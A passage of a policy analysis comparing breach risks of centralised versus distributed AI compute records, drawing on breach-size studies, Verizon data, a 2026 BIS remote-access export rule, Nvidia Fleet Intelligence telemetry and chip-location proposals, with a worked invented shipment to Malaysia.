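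Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, concentrated on the largest breaches. They combined two databases covering many countries and selected 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were fewer than a tenth of all the breaches but accounted for about 99 percent of the records. The researchers had to leave out almost 40 percent of the breaches because their size was unknown.

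They described the large breaches with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a breach larger than u also exceeds x is

(x/u)^−α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to about 0.37 in 2015. At 0.37, multiplying any given size by ten lowers the chance that a breach exceeds it by only 57 percent. When α is below 1 and sizes have no upper limit, the average is infinite, because the chance of larger breaches falls more slowly than their size grows.

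The data suggested an upper limit of around 200 million records per breach, which makes the average finite. With the 2015 estimates, the average large breach exposes about 6.3 million records. Capping every breach at 10 million records would affect only about one large breach in ten, but it would lower the average to about 1.9 million.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) included a breach of 3 billion records, 15 times the supposed maximum of 200 million. That breach accounted for about a fifth of the 14 billion records in the paper's data (the paper gives 30 percent, which doesn't match its own totals). The earlier study had warned that a theft from a company like Facebook or an agency like the NSA might exceed anything in its data.

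The largest possible breach depends on how much data is held in one place, so past breaches are a poor guide to its size. Splitting records among several holders sets a limit in advance, as it would have at Equifax, because a breach of one holder exposes only the records it has. That limit no longer applies if the holders share a weakness, since an attacker could use it to breach them all.

Insurers have found that spreading heavy-tailed risks can fail, or even make matters worse, when the risks are connected. The 2019 study cites work by Eling and Schnell on this "non-diversification trap". An insurer that takes a small share of many companies' risks still pays its share of every very large loss. Dividing a register is different because it makes the largest separate loss smaller, but the warning about connected risks still applies fully.

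Studies have reached different conclusions about whether breaches are getting worse. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in size or frequency, even for breaches of at least 500,000 records, while the 2015 study by Wheatley and colleagues found that large breaches were growing. The 2019 study may partly explain the difference. It covered 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records and separated hacking from lost laptops and accidental disclosures. Hacks that exposed more than a million records became about 19 percent more frequent each year, while the sizes of the other kinds of breach stayed roughly stable. Its data ended in September 2017, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

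The breach sizes in these studies don't indicate how much harm a breach of compute records would do. The theft of a short but complete list of AI computing customers could be a disaster for export enforcement, but it would be too small to count among the large breaches in either study by Wheatley and colleagues.

### Do larger companies have more breaches?

The 2015 study also compared breaches with company size, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. Wheatley and colleagues matched 735 breaches between 2006 and 2015 to 400 of 4,950 companies listed on US stock exchanges. They found that breach frequency rose in proportion to a company's market value to the power of 0.6.

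By that rule, a company worth $10 billion has about ten times as many known breaches as one worth $200 million, despite being worth 50 times as much. If a central store resembled the larger company and had a 2 percent chance of a breach, each of 50 holders resembling the smaller one would have about a 0.2 percent chance. Splitting would then be better than the central store whenever a was above 0.4, which would cover most of the thieves considered earlier.

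This is probably too favourable to splitting. Market value doesn't measure how many sensitive records a company has. A small reseller that starts keeping files for a government also becomes a more attractive target, even if its market value doesn't rise. And the smallest listed companies are still much larger than a reseller with four employees.

The study also counts only known breaches. If nine in ten breaches at the $10 billion company become known but only about one in 12 at the smaller company does, their true breach rates are the same. One in 12 seems low for a listed company, which has to answer to investors, but the share could be even lower for a private reseller without security staff.

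Surveys suggest that many breaches never become public. The listed companies had about 1.5 known breaches a year for every 100 companies. But a Ponemon Institute survey, cited in the 2019 paper by Wheatley and colleagues, estimated that 28 percent of firms had a breach of up to 100,000 records in 2018. A KPMG survey implies that about 38 percent of small British businesses had a breach in 2015. Surveys can pick up minor incidents that no database would include, and companies that have had a breach may be more willing to answer.

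Fifty equal holders break even at 14 percent when a = 1.5, which is far above the 0.2 percent from the listed companies and far below the 38 percent from the survey. The model uses the chance of losing a holder's whole set of compute records, which neither figure measures.

Larger companies also tended to have larger breaches. The 90th-percentile breach size rose with market value to the power of about 0.66, then levelled off for companies worth more than $10 billion. But large companies had plenty of small breaches too. The 2015 study suggests that thieves usually get into only one division, so the size of the largest division limits the damage. Sony, for example, had separate breaches at its PlayStation network in 2011 and its film studio in 2014. If this is right, an agency could limit its losses by dividing its own systems properly, without giving the records to other companies.

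The evidence for this is indirect, because it rests on breach sizes and division sizes growing with the company in similar ways. Edwards and colleagues also looked for a relationship between breach size and student numbers at US universities and found no significant one. Student numbers may be a poor guide to how much data a university has, but they seem no worse than share price is for a company.

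### What larger breaches cost

Studies of cost provide estimates of a, the exponent that describes how harm grows with the size of a theft. The 2019 paper by Wheatley and colleagues reviews several. Jacobs found that the cost of a moderate breach rose with the number of records to the power of 0.76, so doubling the records raised the cost by about 69 percent. Romanosky, who included larger breaches, found a power of only 0.3, which means an increase of about 23 percent for twice as many records.

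Both estimates of a are below 1, which favours a central store. If a central store has a 2 percent breach risk, spreading the records equally across 50 holders is better only if each holder's risk is below 0.8 percent at a = 0.76, or below about 0.13 percent at a = 0.3.

However, these estimates measure financial losses from personal data, and the reasons those losses grow slowly with breach size don't apply well to compute records. Wheatley and colleagues point out that large breaches are more visible and take criminals longer to exploit, which gives victims time to limit the damage. Compute records would give victims less time, because an intelligence service can read 3,000 customer records in an afternoon, far faster than a criminal can defraud 100 million people. The low estimates of a are therefore weak evidence against splitting a compute register.

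The researchers also note a problem with measuring each breach separately, since thieves can combine data from several breaches. The security researcher Troy Hunt publicised one such collection with 773 million items. Wheatley and colleagues did not count such collections as new breaches. This avoids counting the same records twice, but it also leaves out any extra harm from combining them. That extra harm is the main reason to think a is above 1 for a rival government.

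### Suppliers and small companies in Verizon's data

The telecoms company Verizon publishes much newer figures in an annual report. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The data is from 2025, and Verizon (2026) acknowledges that it predates the latest AI models.

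Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that a third party, such as a supplier, was involved in 48 percent of the breaches, up from 30 percent in the previous report. The figure was 15 percent the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). These figures are a good reason to take shared suppliers seriously, but they don't give a value for q.

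Campaigns like the Salesloft thefts, which Expert Insights says the report cites as a textbook case, are hard to count. Wheatley and colleagues note that a breach at a common supplier can count as one event or as a separate event at each customer. Suppose 100 companies have unrelated breaches and a single theft at a supplier exposes another 92 companies. Third parties are then involved in 92 of the 192 breaches, or 48 percent, but in only one of the 101 attacks. To estimate q, a regulator would need to know how often such thefts happen and what share of the holders each one reaches.

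Verizon's sample isn't random either. Outside organisations contribute to the report, and SAFE Security, the security company that published *2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes itself as one of them. A change in who contributes could alter the percentages even if nothing else changed. The rise from 15 to 48 percent in two years is probably too large to come entirely from such a change, but part of it could.

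Thieves are also relying less on stolen passwords. Exploiting software flaws was the first step in 31 percent of breaches, making it the most common way in for the first time in 19 years of reports. Misused passwords and other credentials accounted for 13 percent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. A second login factor protects much less against attacks on unpatched servers than against stolen passwords, so this shift adds to the disadvantage of small holders that are slow to install updates.

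*Verizon DBIR 2026*, a blog post by the security firm NeoGuard, says that small and medium-sized companies are 96 percent of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data. This doesn't prove that they are less secure than large companies, because most companies are small. Wheatley and colleagues count about 109,000 US firms with more than 100 employees out of 6 million, or 1.8 percent. If the ransomware figure used the same dividing line, the larger firms would be 4 percent of the victims but only 1.8 percent of all firms, so each would be more than twice as likely as a smaller firm to be a victim. Verizon's data is international and the dividing line may differ, so this calculation doesn't establish that larger firms are at greater risk.

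### The missing rate per record

None of these studies covers compute records, and none measures how often a given record leaks from a small holder compared with a large one. Measuring that would require knowing how many records each organisation holds, including organisations that never have a breach. Wheatley and colleagues say that academic studies lack this information. Without it, researchers can't tell whether 50 stolen files were everything a reseller had or a tiny fraction of a cloud company's archive.

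Suppose a large company has a million records and loses 10,000 a year on average, while 100 small companies have 1,000 records each and together lose 3,000. The large company loses more than three times as many records, but a record at a small company is three times as likely to leak. A regulator could calculate these rates if it required every holder of compute records to report how many it keeps. It would also need outside tests to find breaches that the holders missed.

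Even then, reliable breach rates would take years to collect. Fifty holders, each with a 6 percent annual risk, would have about three breaches a year in total, too few to show quickly whether small holders were breached more often than large ones.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest learning from near misses, as the nuclear industry tries to do. The 2011 tsunami in Japan struck the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant as well as Fukushima Daiichi, but Daini kept one outside power line and avoided a complete blackout. In a count of disasters, Daini would appear as a success, although it may only have been lucky. A reseller that finds its customer files open to the internet, with no sign that anyone has copied them, is in a similar position. If holders had to report such cases, a regulator could start comparing small companies with large ones before many of them had lost anything.

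## The November 2026 US export rule and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: where compute records sit now

The US government and Nvidia are changing who has compute records. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires chip sellers to find out who rents computing power from their customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects data directly from servers in other companies' buildings. Both mostly add copies to the scattered private records, and neither replaces those records with a single register.

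### What sellers must now find out

The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't lawfully buy. BIS (2026) describes this as circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

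To show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, the seller must get information about the data center's KYC checks, including whether anyone in those countries owns or controls any of the center's customers. The seller must also be able to pass this information to BIS. If the data center can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knew, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The seller can overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt before shipping.

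The rule spreads records by copying them. A tenant's ownership details used to stay with the cloud company that rented it the chips, but now some version of them also goes to whoever sells that company its servers. A cloud company that buys from five suppliers has to satisfy all five, so its tenants' secrecy depends on the least secure supplier.

How much gets copied will depend on what suppliers think is enough. One supplier might accept a signed statement that no customer has Chinese owners, while another might ask for the names and shareholdings of every customer. Suppliers' lawyers will probably recommend asking for more, because asking for too little risks breaking export law, while asking for too much only means storing a bigger file.

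Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule may also require a licence when a tenant has no Chinese owner, if that tenant is training AI models for a company that does have one. A supplier may therefore have to ask who its tenants work for, as well as who they are. The rule also adds up computing power across linked data centers that operate as a single pool, so a supplier to one site may need to know about capacity at others.

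The questions continue after the sale, because a data center that later starts providing too much computing power to covered companies needs permission, even if nobody moves a chip. National Law Review (2026) advises suppliers to consider whether they can spot such changes after delivery. If suppliers ask for new information every year, they will also accumulate old versions, in which a thief can see how a cloud company's customer list has grown.

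BIS has left KYC checks with the recipient before. A January 2026 rule on chips for China, in the Federal Register (2026), made it a condition that the recipient use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The November rule could work similarly if BIS told suppliers that a short, audited answer was enough. A data center might state how much computing power it rents to covered companies, how many tenants it has checked, and which auditor examined the files. Commenters can ask BIS for this until 19 January 2027.

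### A threshold of about 758 H100 chips

The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Dividing 12 million by the exact TPP gives 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

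Fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, as are five of its racks with 72 B200 chips each.

This threshold is much lower than Egan and Heim's, which was roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 758 H100s would need nearly three years to do that much computing. The November rule therefore applies to far smaller users, and the ownership question covers every data center customer, including those renting a single server.

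The resulting files will describe many companies that have nothing to do with China or frontier AI. Most of these entries are probably worthless to a rival government, but they create a new risk for the companies listed, with no obvious benefit to them. A supplier could reduce this risk by asking for names only when the computing power of a tenant, or the combined computing power of tenants with the same owner, approaches the threshold.

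The rule's text doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. The new copies of compute records therefore leave out a large amount of the world's computing power.

### What goes to BIS

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of smuggling. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US is exempt if the seller reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must make the report.

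The report is due on the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists its contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's export-control category, name and stock code;
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The list doesn't include serial numbers. If agents found a smuggled server in Shenzhen, BIS couldn't tell from these reports alone which company had bought it and would have to ask the manufacturer. Leaving serial numbers out does little for secrecy, because a thief who learns that a named company received 1,000 chips in Malaysia rarely needs them. Adding them would make the reports much more useful to export officers and increase the risk only slightly.

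BIS will also receive information more sensitive than the monthly reports. Foreign data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Their applications will presumably describe those customers. BIS says a 2023 control already applied where a covered company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it wants companies that broke this control to report themselves. Companies that rely on the exemption for product-recommendation systems must also file a report.

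BIS is getting a central store of the cases that would most interest a foreign intelligence service, though not a complete list of anyone's tenants. A thief could learn which Chinese companies BIS knows about and, by checking them against its own information, which ones BIS has missed. Foreign hackers have stolen from the department before, when Storm-0558 took the Commerce Secretary's email.

Host governments may also have central copies. After the rule came out, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government tracks advanced chip use in the country and knows exactly how data centers there deploy the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. If that is right, a server in Singapore may appear in two governments' files, and a breach of either would expose it.

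### How long the files last and who protects them

US export regulations generally require companies to keep records of a controlled transaction for five years. If suppliers treat tenants' ownership details as part of the transaction, which seems the cautious reading, they can't delete those details after making their decision. At a 6 percent annual breach risk, a file kept for five years has about a 27 percent chance of leaking, compared with about 1.5 percent if it is deleted after three months.

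Suppliers seem to have no new duty to protect the records they collect. National Law Review recommends that companies review their screening, watch for changes of use and prepare to file reports, but its list of steps doesn't include securing the files. This isn't proof, because a summary can leave things out, but a security standard for every server distributor would be expensive, and a law firm would probably warn its clients about it.

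The rule also ended the Data Center Validated End User programme, which did have a security standard. BIS created the programme with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) to let approved data centers receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The conditions BIS set out in January 2025 required a data center to meet the security controls that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and to have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The data center also needed guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and a plan for vetting everyone with access to the building or its systems.

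CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that these conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026. Removing them probably made less difference than it appears to, because they bound only data centers that wanted this form of approval and were mainly meant to prevent the theft of chips and AI models. The same controls might have helped protect a billing database, but they wouldn't have protected a distributor's customer files, because distributors weren't part of the programme.

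Ending the programme also removed a central copy. Twice a year, each approved company would have had to give BIS a complete count of its advanced chips at every facility, including chips it had lost, moved or resold. The new monthly reports cover deliveries instead. Someone with two years of these reports could estimate how many chips each US-owned company had received in the five countries, but wouldn't know where it had installed them.

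A court might strike down part of the November rule. BIS had told companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, because BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access that never passed (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If the rule were struck down, suppliers would still have the files they had collected, much as CISA kept chemical companies' files after its legal authority lapsed. BIS could prevent this by requiring suppliers to delete the files if the duty to collect them ends.

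### What Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia

To use Fleet Intelligence, a data center operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads measurements such as how hard each chip is working, how much power it uses and whether it is producing errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. The operator sees the results in an online service and uses them to find overheating or faulty chips in a fleet of thousands.

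In December 2025, Nvidia described the software as optional. The company said the agent could only read data and could not change how a chip runs, and that it planned to publish the agent's code. Publishing the code would let an operator check what leaves the server. The operator has much less control over the data once Nvidia has it, because the portal that displays the data runs in Nvidia's cloud.

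Installing the agent is also becoming less voluntary. By November 2026, the service reportedly covered at least 100,000 chips, and Nvidia had set a 30 November deadline for neoclouds outside the US to start using it. A neocloud that refuses risks its relationship with the supplier of its main product.

Measurements from a chip don't include the tenant's name, passports or bills. But a thief could use them, like the measurements testers saw at one neocloud, to estimate the size of a training run, and might guess the customer from the news.

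Nvidia can also estimate where a server is, reportedly by timing messages between it and Nvidia's own machines. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the server is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server that answers a machine in Singapore that fast could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or southern Thailand, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. An operator can make a server seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make the signal travel faster than light to make the server seem closer.

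This estimate is quite useful for export enforcement because it can rule out China, but it is not very useful for sabotage because it doesn't reveal the building. A customer's own labels might reveal more, for example if the customer names a group of servers after the town they are in. Nvidia could keep the result of the check and discard the exact timings, and operators could use meaningless labels. The risk from stolen location data would then be much smaller than the phrase "location tracking" suggests.

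Usage data is harder to blur without making the service less useful. Suppose 50 equal cloud companies each have a 6 percent chance of a breach and Nvidia has a 2 percent chance. If only the cloud companies hold the usage records, the expected harm from breaches at a = 1.5 is about 0.8 percent of the harm from losing every record. Copying all the records to Nvidia raises this to about 2.8 percent. An operator that kept the detailed measurements on its own machines, and sent Nvidia only a chip's identity and its location check result, would avoid most of the increase.

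The agent could also become a shared weakness, because the same program would run on every server at many neoclouds. The Salesloft thieves reached hundreds of companies through one chatbot. The agent's read-only design limits what Nvidia can do through it, but a flaw might let an attacker do more. Operators can reduce this risk by giving the agent few permissions and blocking incoming connections to it.

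### The Chip Security Act and the objection to tracking

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. In its original form, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when the Congress considering it ends.

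Critics object that chip tracking creates a new target for hackers. One possible target is the mechanism in or around the chip, which a hacker might use to spy on the machine or switch it off. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, saying that building back doors or kill switches into chips would help hackers. A check that only times a reply needs neither a back door nor a kill switch, so this objection depends on the design.

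The other target is the database of results. The objection is right about this risk, but Nvidia already holds such a database for neoclouds that use Fleet Intelligence. The bill would matter mainly if it created another. As introduced, it would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, a central register of the kind Sastry and colleagues described. If Nvidia and the department each had a 2 percent annual breach risk, the chance that at least one of them would lose the whole set in a year would be about 4 percent.

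Congress could require location checks without requiring a register of chips. Nvidia would test each chip's location and tell BIS only about those that failed or stopped responding. BIS would have the short list of suspicious chips it needs, and a thief who broke into its records would learn little about Nvidia's other customers. But BIS would have to trust Nvidia to report its own customers, so it would want an outside auditor to test the system from time to time.

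### The list at the factory

A nearly complete central store is hard to avoid for one kind of compute record, the list of chips manufactured. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, can count them and list their identifiers. It can do this before any are sold, so no arrangement among distributors can divide the list.

One proposal would use this list to catch missing chips without giving the list to a regulator. TSMC would commit to the list cryptographically by publishing a short fingerprint calculated from all the entries. Nobody could reconstruct the list from the fingerprint, but if TSMC changed even one entry, the fingerprint would no longer match.

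To make single entries checkable, TSMC would calculate a fingerprint of each chip's entry, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one was left. To prove that a chip is on the list, TSMC would reveal that chip's entry and the fingerprint paired with it at each step. For 10 million chips, this takes 24 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte, and the other entries remain secret. TSMC would have to mix a random number into each entry, because identifiers often follow a pattern and a thief could otherwise guess them and check the guesses against the fingerprints.

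An auditor could use the commitment to check that Nvidia's sales records account for every chip. If TSMC committed to 10 million identifiers and Nvidia could explain only 9.98 million, someone would have to find the other 20,000. TSMC couldn't quietly shorten the list afterwards to hide the gap. But TSMC could have left chips off the original list, since the method proves only that the list hasn't changed.

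The proposal adds almost no breach risk, because the list stays where it is, and it doesn't reduce the existing risk. But a stolen list of identifiers would contain nothing about who owns the chips or where they are, so it would mostly help a thief who already had other records to match with it.

### One shipment to Malaysia

An invented shipment shows how these copies add up. Alder Fork Cloud, a Colorado company, owns a data center in Johor, Malaysia. In January 2027 it buys 128 servers, each with eight B300 chips, from Quillmere Supply, an Ohio distributor that bought them from Ostrander Systems, a Texas server maker. One tenant in Johor will be Saltmarsh Language Labs, the imaginary Irish company whose KYC file appeared earlier.

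Because Alder Fork is American, Quillmere doesn't need a licence for Malaysia, but it has to file a report by 1 February:

> Quillmere Supply, Ohio, shipped 128 eight-chip B300 servers to Alder Fork Cloud, Colorado, on 12 January 2027, with Malaysia as the destination. The servers have stock code OS-8300, fall under category 4A090.a, and have a total TPP of 55.3 million. Neither company has a parent company, and there are no additional end users.

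WilmerHale notes that the data center control has no exception for data centers that US companies run, so Quillmere has to ask about tenants even when the owner is American. Alder Fork would cross the threshold if it rented just 28 of the 128 servers to Chinese companies. Quillmere asks who owns each tenant, and Alder Fork sends a list.

The table shows which records each party holds. It assumes that Alder Fork uses Fleet Intelligence, that a tenant doesn't count as an end user in the monthly report, and that Quillmere keeps the ownership list. TSMC, Nvidia and BIS each have a 2 percent annual chance of a breach, the other three companies each have a 6 percent chance, and all breaches are independent.

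| Record | Holders | Arrangement | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | TSMC, Nvidia, Ostrander, Alder Fork | Copied, with central lists at TSMC and Nvidia | 15% |
| Owner and number of chips | Quillmere, Alder Fork, BIS, Nvidia | Copied, with central copies at BIS and Nvidia | 15% |
| Delivery address | Quillmere, Alder Fork | Copied | 12% |
| Owners of each tenant | Quillmere, Alder Fork | Copied | 12% |
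| Current location | Alder Fork (exact), Nvidia (estimate) | Copied, with a central estimate at Nvidia | 8% |
| How hard the chips are working | Alder Fork, Nvidia | Copied, with a central copy at Nvidia | 8% |
| Tenants' passports and bills | Alder Fork | Split among cloud companies | 6% |

Without the rule and Fleet Intelligence, only Quillmere and Alder Fork would have known how many chips Alder Fork bought, and the chance of a leak would have been 12 percent. The copies at BIS and Nvidia add about 3 percentage points, a modest increase for Alder Fork. But both also have the same information about many other companies, so a breach at either would be much worse than one at Quillmere.

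The risk of a leak increases proportionally most for Saltmarsh's ownership record. When only Alder Fork held it, the chance of a leak was 6 percent, and Quillmere's copy raises this to 12 percent. If Alder Fork buys equipment from five such suppliers and each keeps a copy, the chance is 31 percent. Saltmarsh has no contract with any of the five and may not know they exist.

Quillmere could also hold more records than it appears to. If it sells to ten cloud companies, it has ten lists of tenants. Suppose 50 equal cloud companies each have their own distributor, and each distributor has a 6 percent breach risk. At a = 1.5, the expected harm from the distributors' copies is about 0.8 percent of the harm from total loss. If five distributors serve all 50 companies, it is about 2.7 percent. An export rule could therefore create several partial registers at companies that nobody chose for their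 security.

### A register at BIS instead of the copies, or on top of them

Some of this copying would be unnecessary if BIS kept a single register of tenants and their owners. A distributor would ask BIS whether it could ship to a particular data center, and BIS would answer yes or no. The effect on breach risk would depend on which private copies the register replaced.

The next table compares five arrangements for tenants' ownership records. As before, 50 cloud companies have equal numbers of tenants and a 6 percent breach risk each. Each company uses its own distributor, which also has a 6 percent risk, and BIS has a 2 percent risk. The last two columns use a = 1.5 and give expected harm as a share of the harm from total loss.

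| Who has the records | Chance that one tenant's record leaks | Chance that everything leaks | Expected harm if each theft stays separate | Expected harm if one buyer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies and distributors, as now | 12% | almost zero | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| BIS only | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| BIS and cloud companies | 8% | 2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| BIS, cloud companies and distributors | 13% | 2% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
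| Cloud companies only | 6% | almost zero | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Adding the register on top of the existing copies is the worst choice, or tied for worst, in four of the columns. This could plausibly happen, because cloud companies and distributors would still have their old files, and a distributor might want to keep asking questions to protect itself in case BIS made a mistake.

A register that replaced every private copy would protect individual tenants best, but it isn't realistic because cloud companies would still need their own customer records. The third row shows the realistic version, in which BIS takes over from the distributors and the cloud companies keep their files. This lowers a tenant's risk from 12 percent under the present arrangement to 8 percent, but it creates a chance of losing everything, where before there was almost none.

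Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on who steals the records. The present arrangement does less expected harm if each theft goes to a different criminal, but the BIS register is slightly better if one foreign intelligence service collects everything. That advantage disappears if BIS's breach risk is above about 2.6 percent, and nobody knows the risk to within half a percentage point. The difference is too small to justify a government's decision to build or reject a register.

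The option in the last row has a larger and more reliable advantage. Cloud companies keep the records, and distributors get only a short, audited answer about whether any tenants are a problem. This halves a tenant's risk compared with now and has the lowest expected harm whether or not one buyer gets everything. It would also cost much less than a new register.

This arrangement relies on cloud companies telling the truth, which a smuggler's front company would not do. Auditors would therefore have to examine the original files on the cloud company's premises and take no copies, or they would become another central store. BIS could also demand the full files from a company it had reason to suspect. Audits are still less likely to expose a false owner than a permanent register would be, because a register allows the same owner's tenants to be compared across 50 companies, so some smugglers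 would probably get through.

A shared weakness would also reduce the advantage. If all 50 cloud companies kept their KYC files on one platform with a 1 percent chance of exposing everything, the expected harm in the last row would rise to 1.8 percent if each theft stayed separate and to 2.6 percent if one buyer got everything. The second figure is higher than the one for a BIS-only register. Before settling on this arrangement, BIS would want to ask the cloud companies which identity-checking services and storage platforms they use. The November rule makes suppliers ask a great deal about tenants, and adding a question about where the answers are stored would take very little effort.
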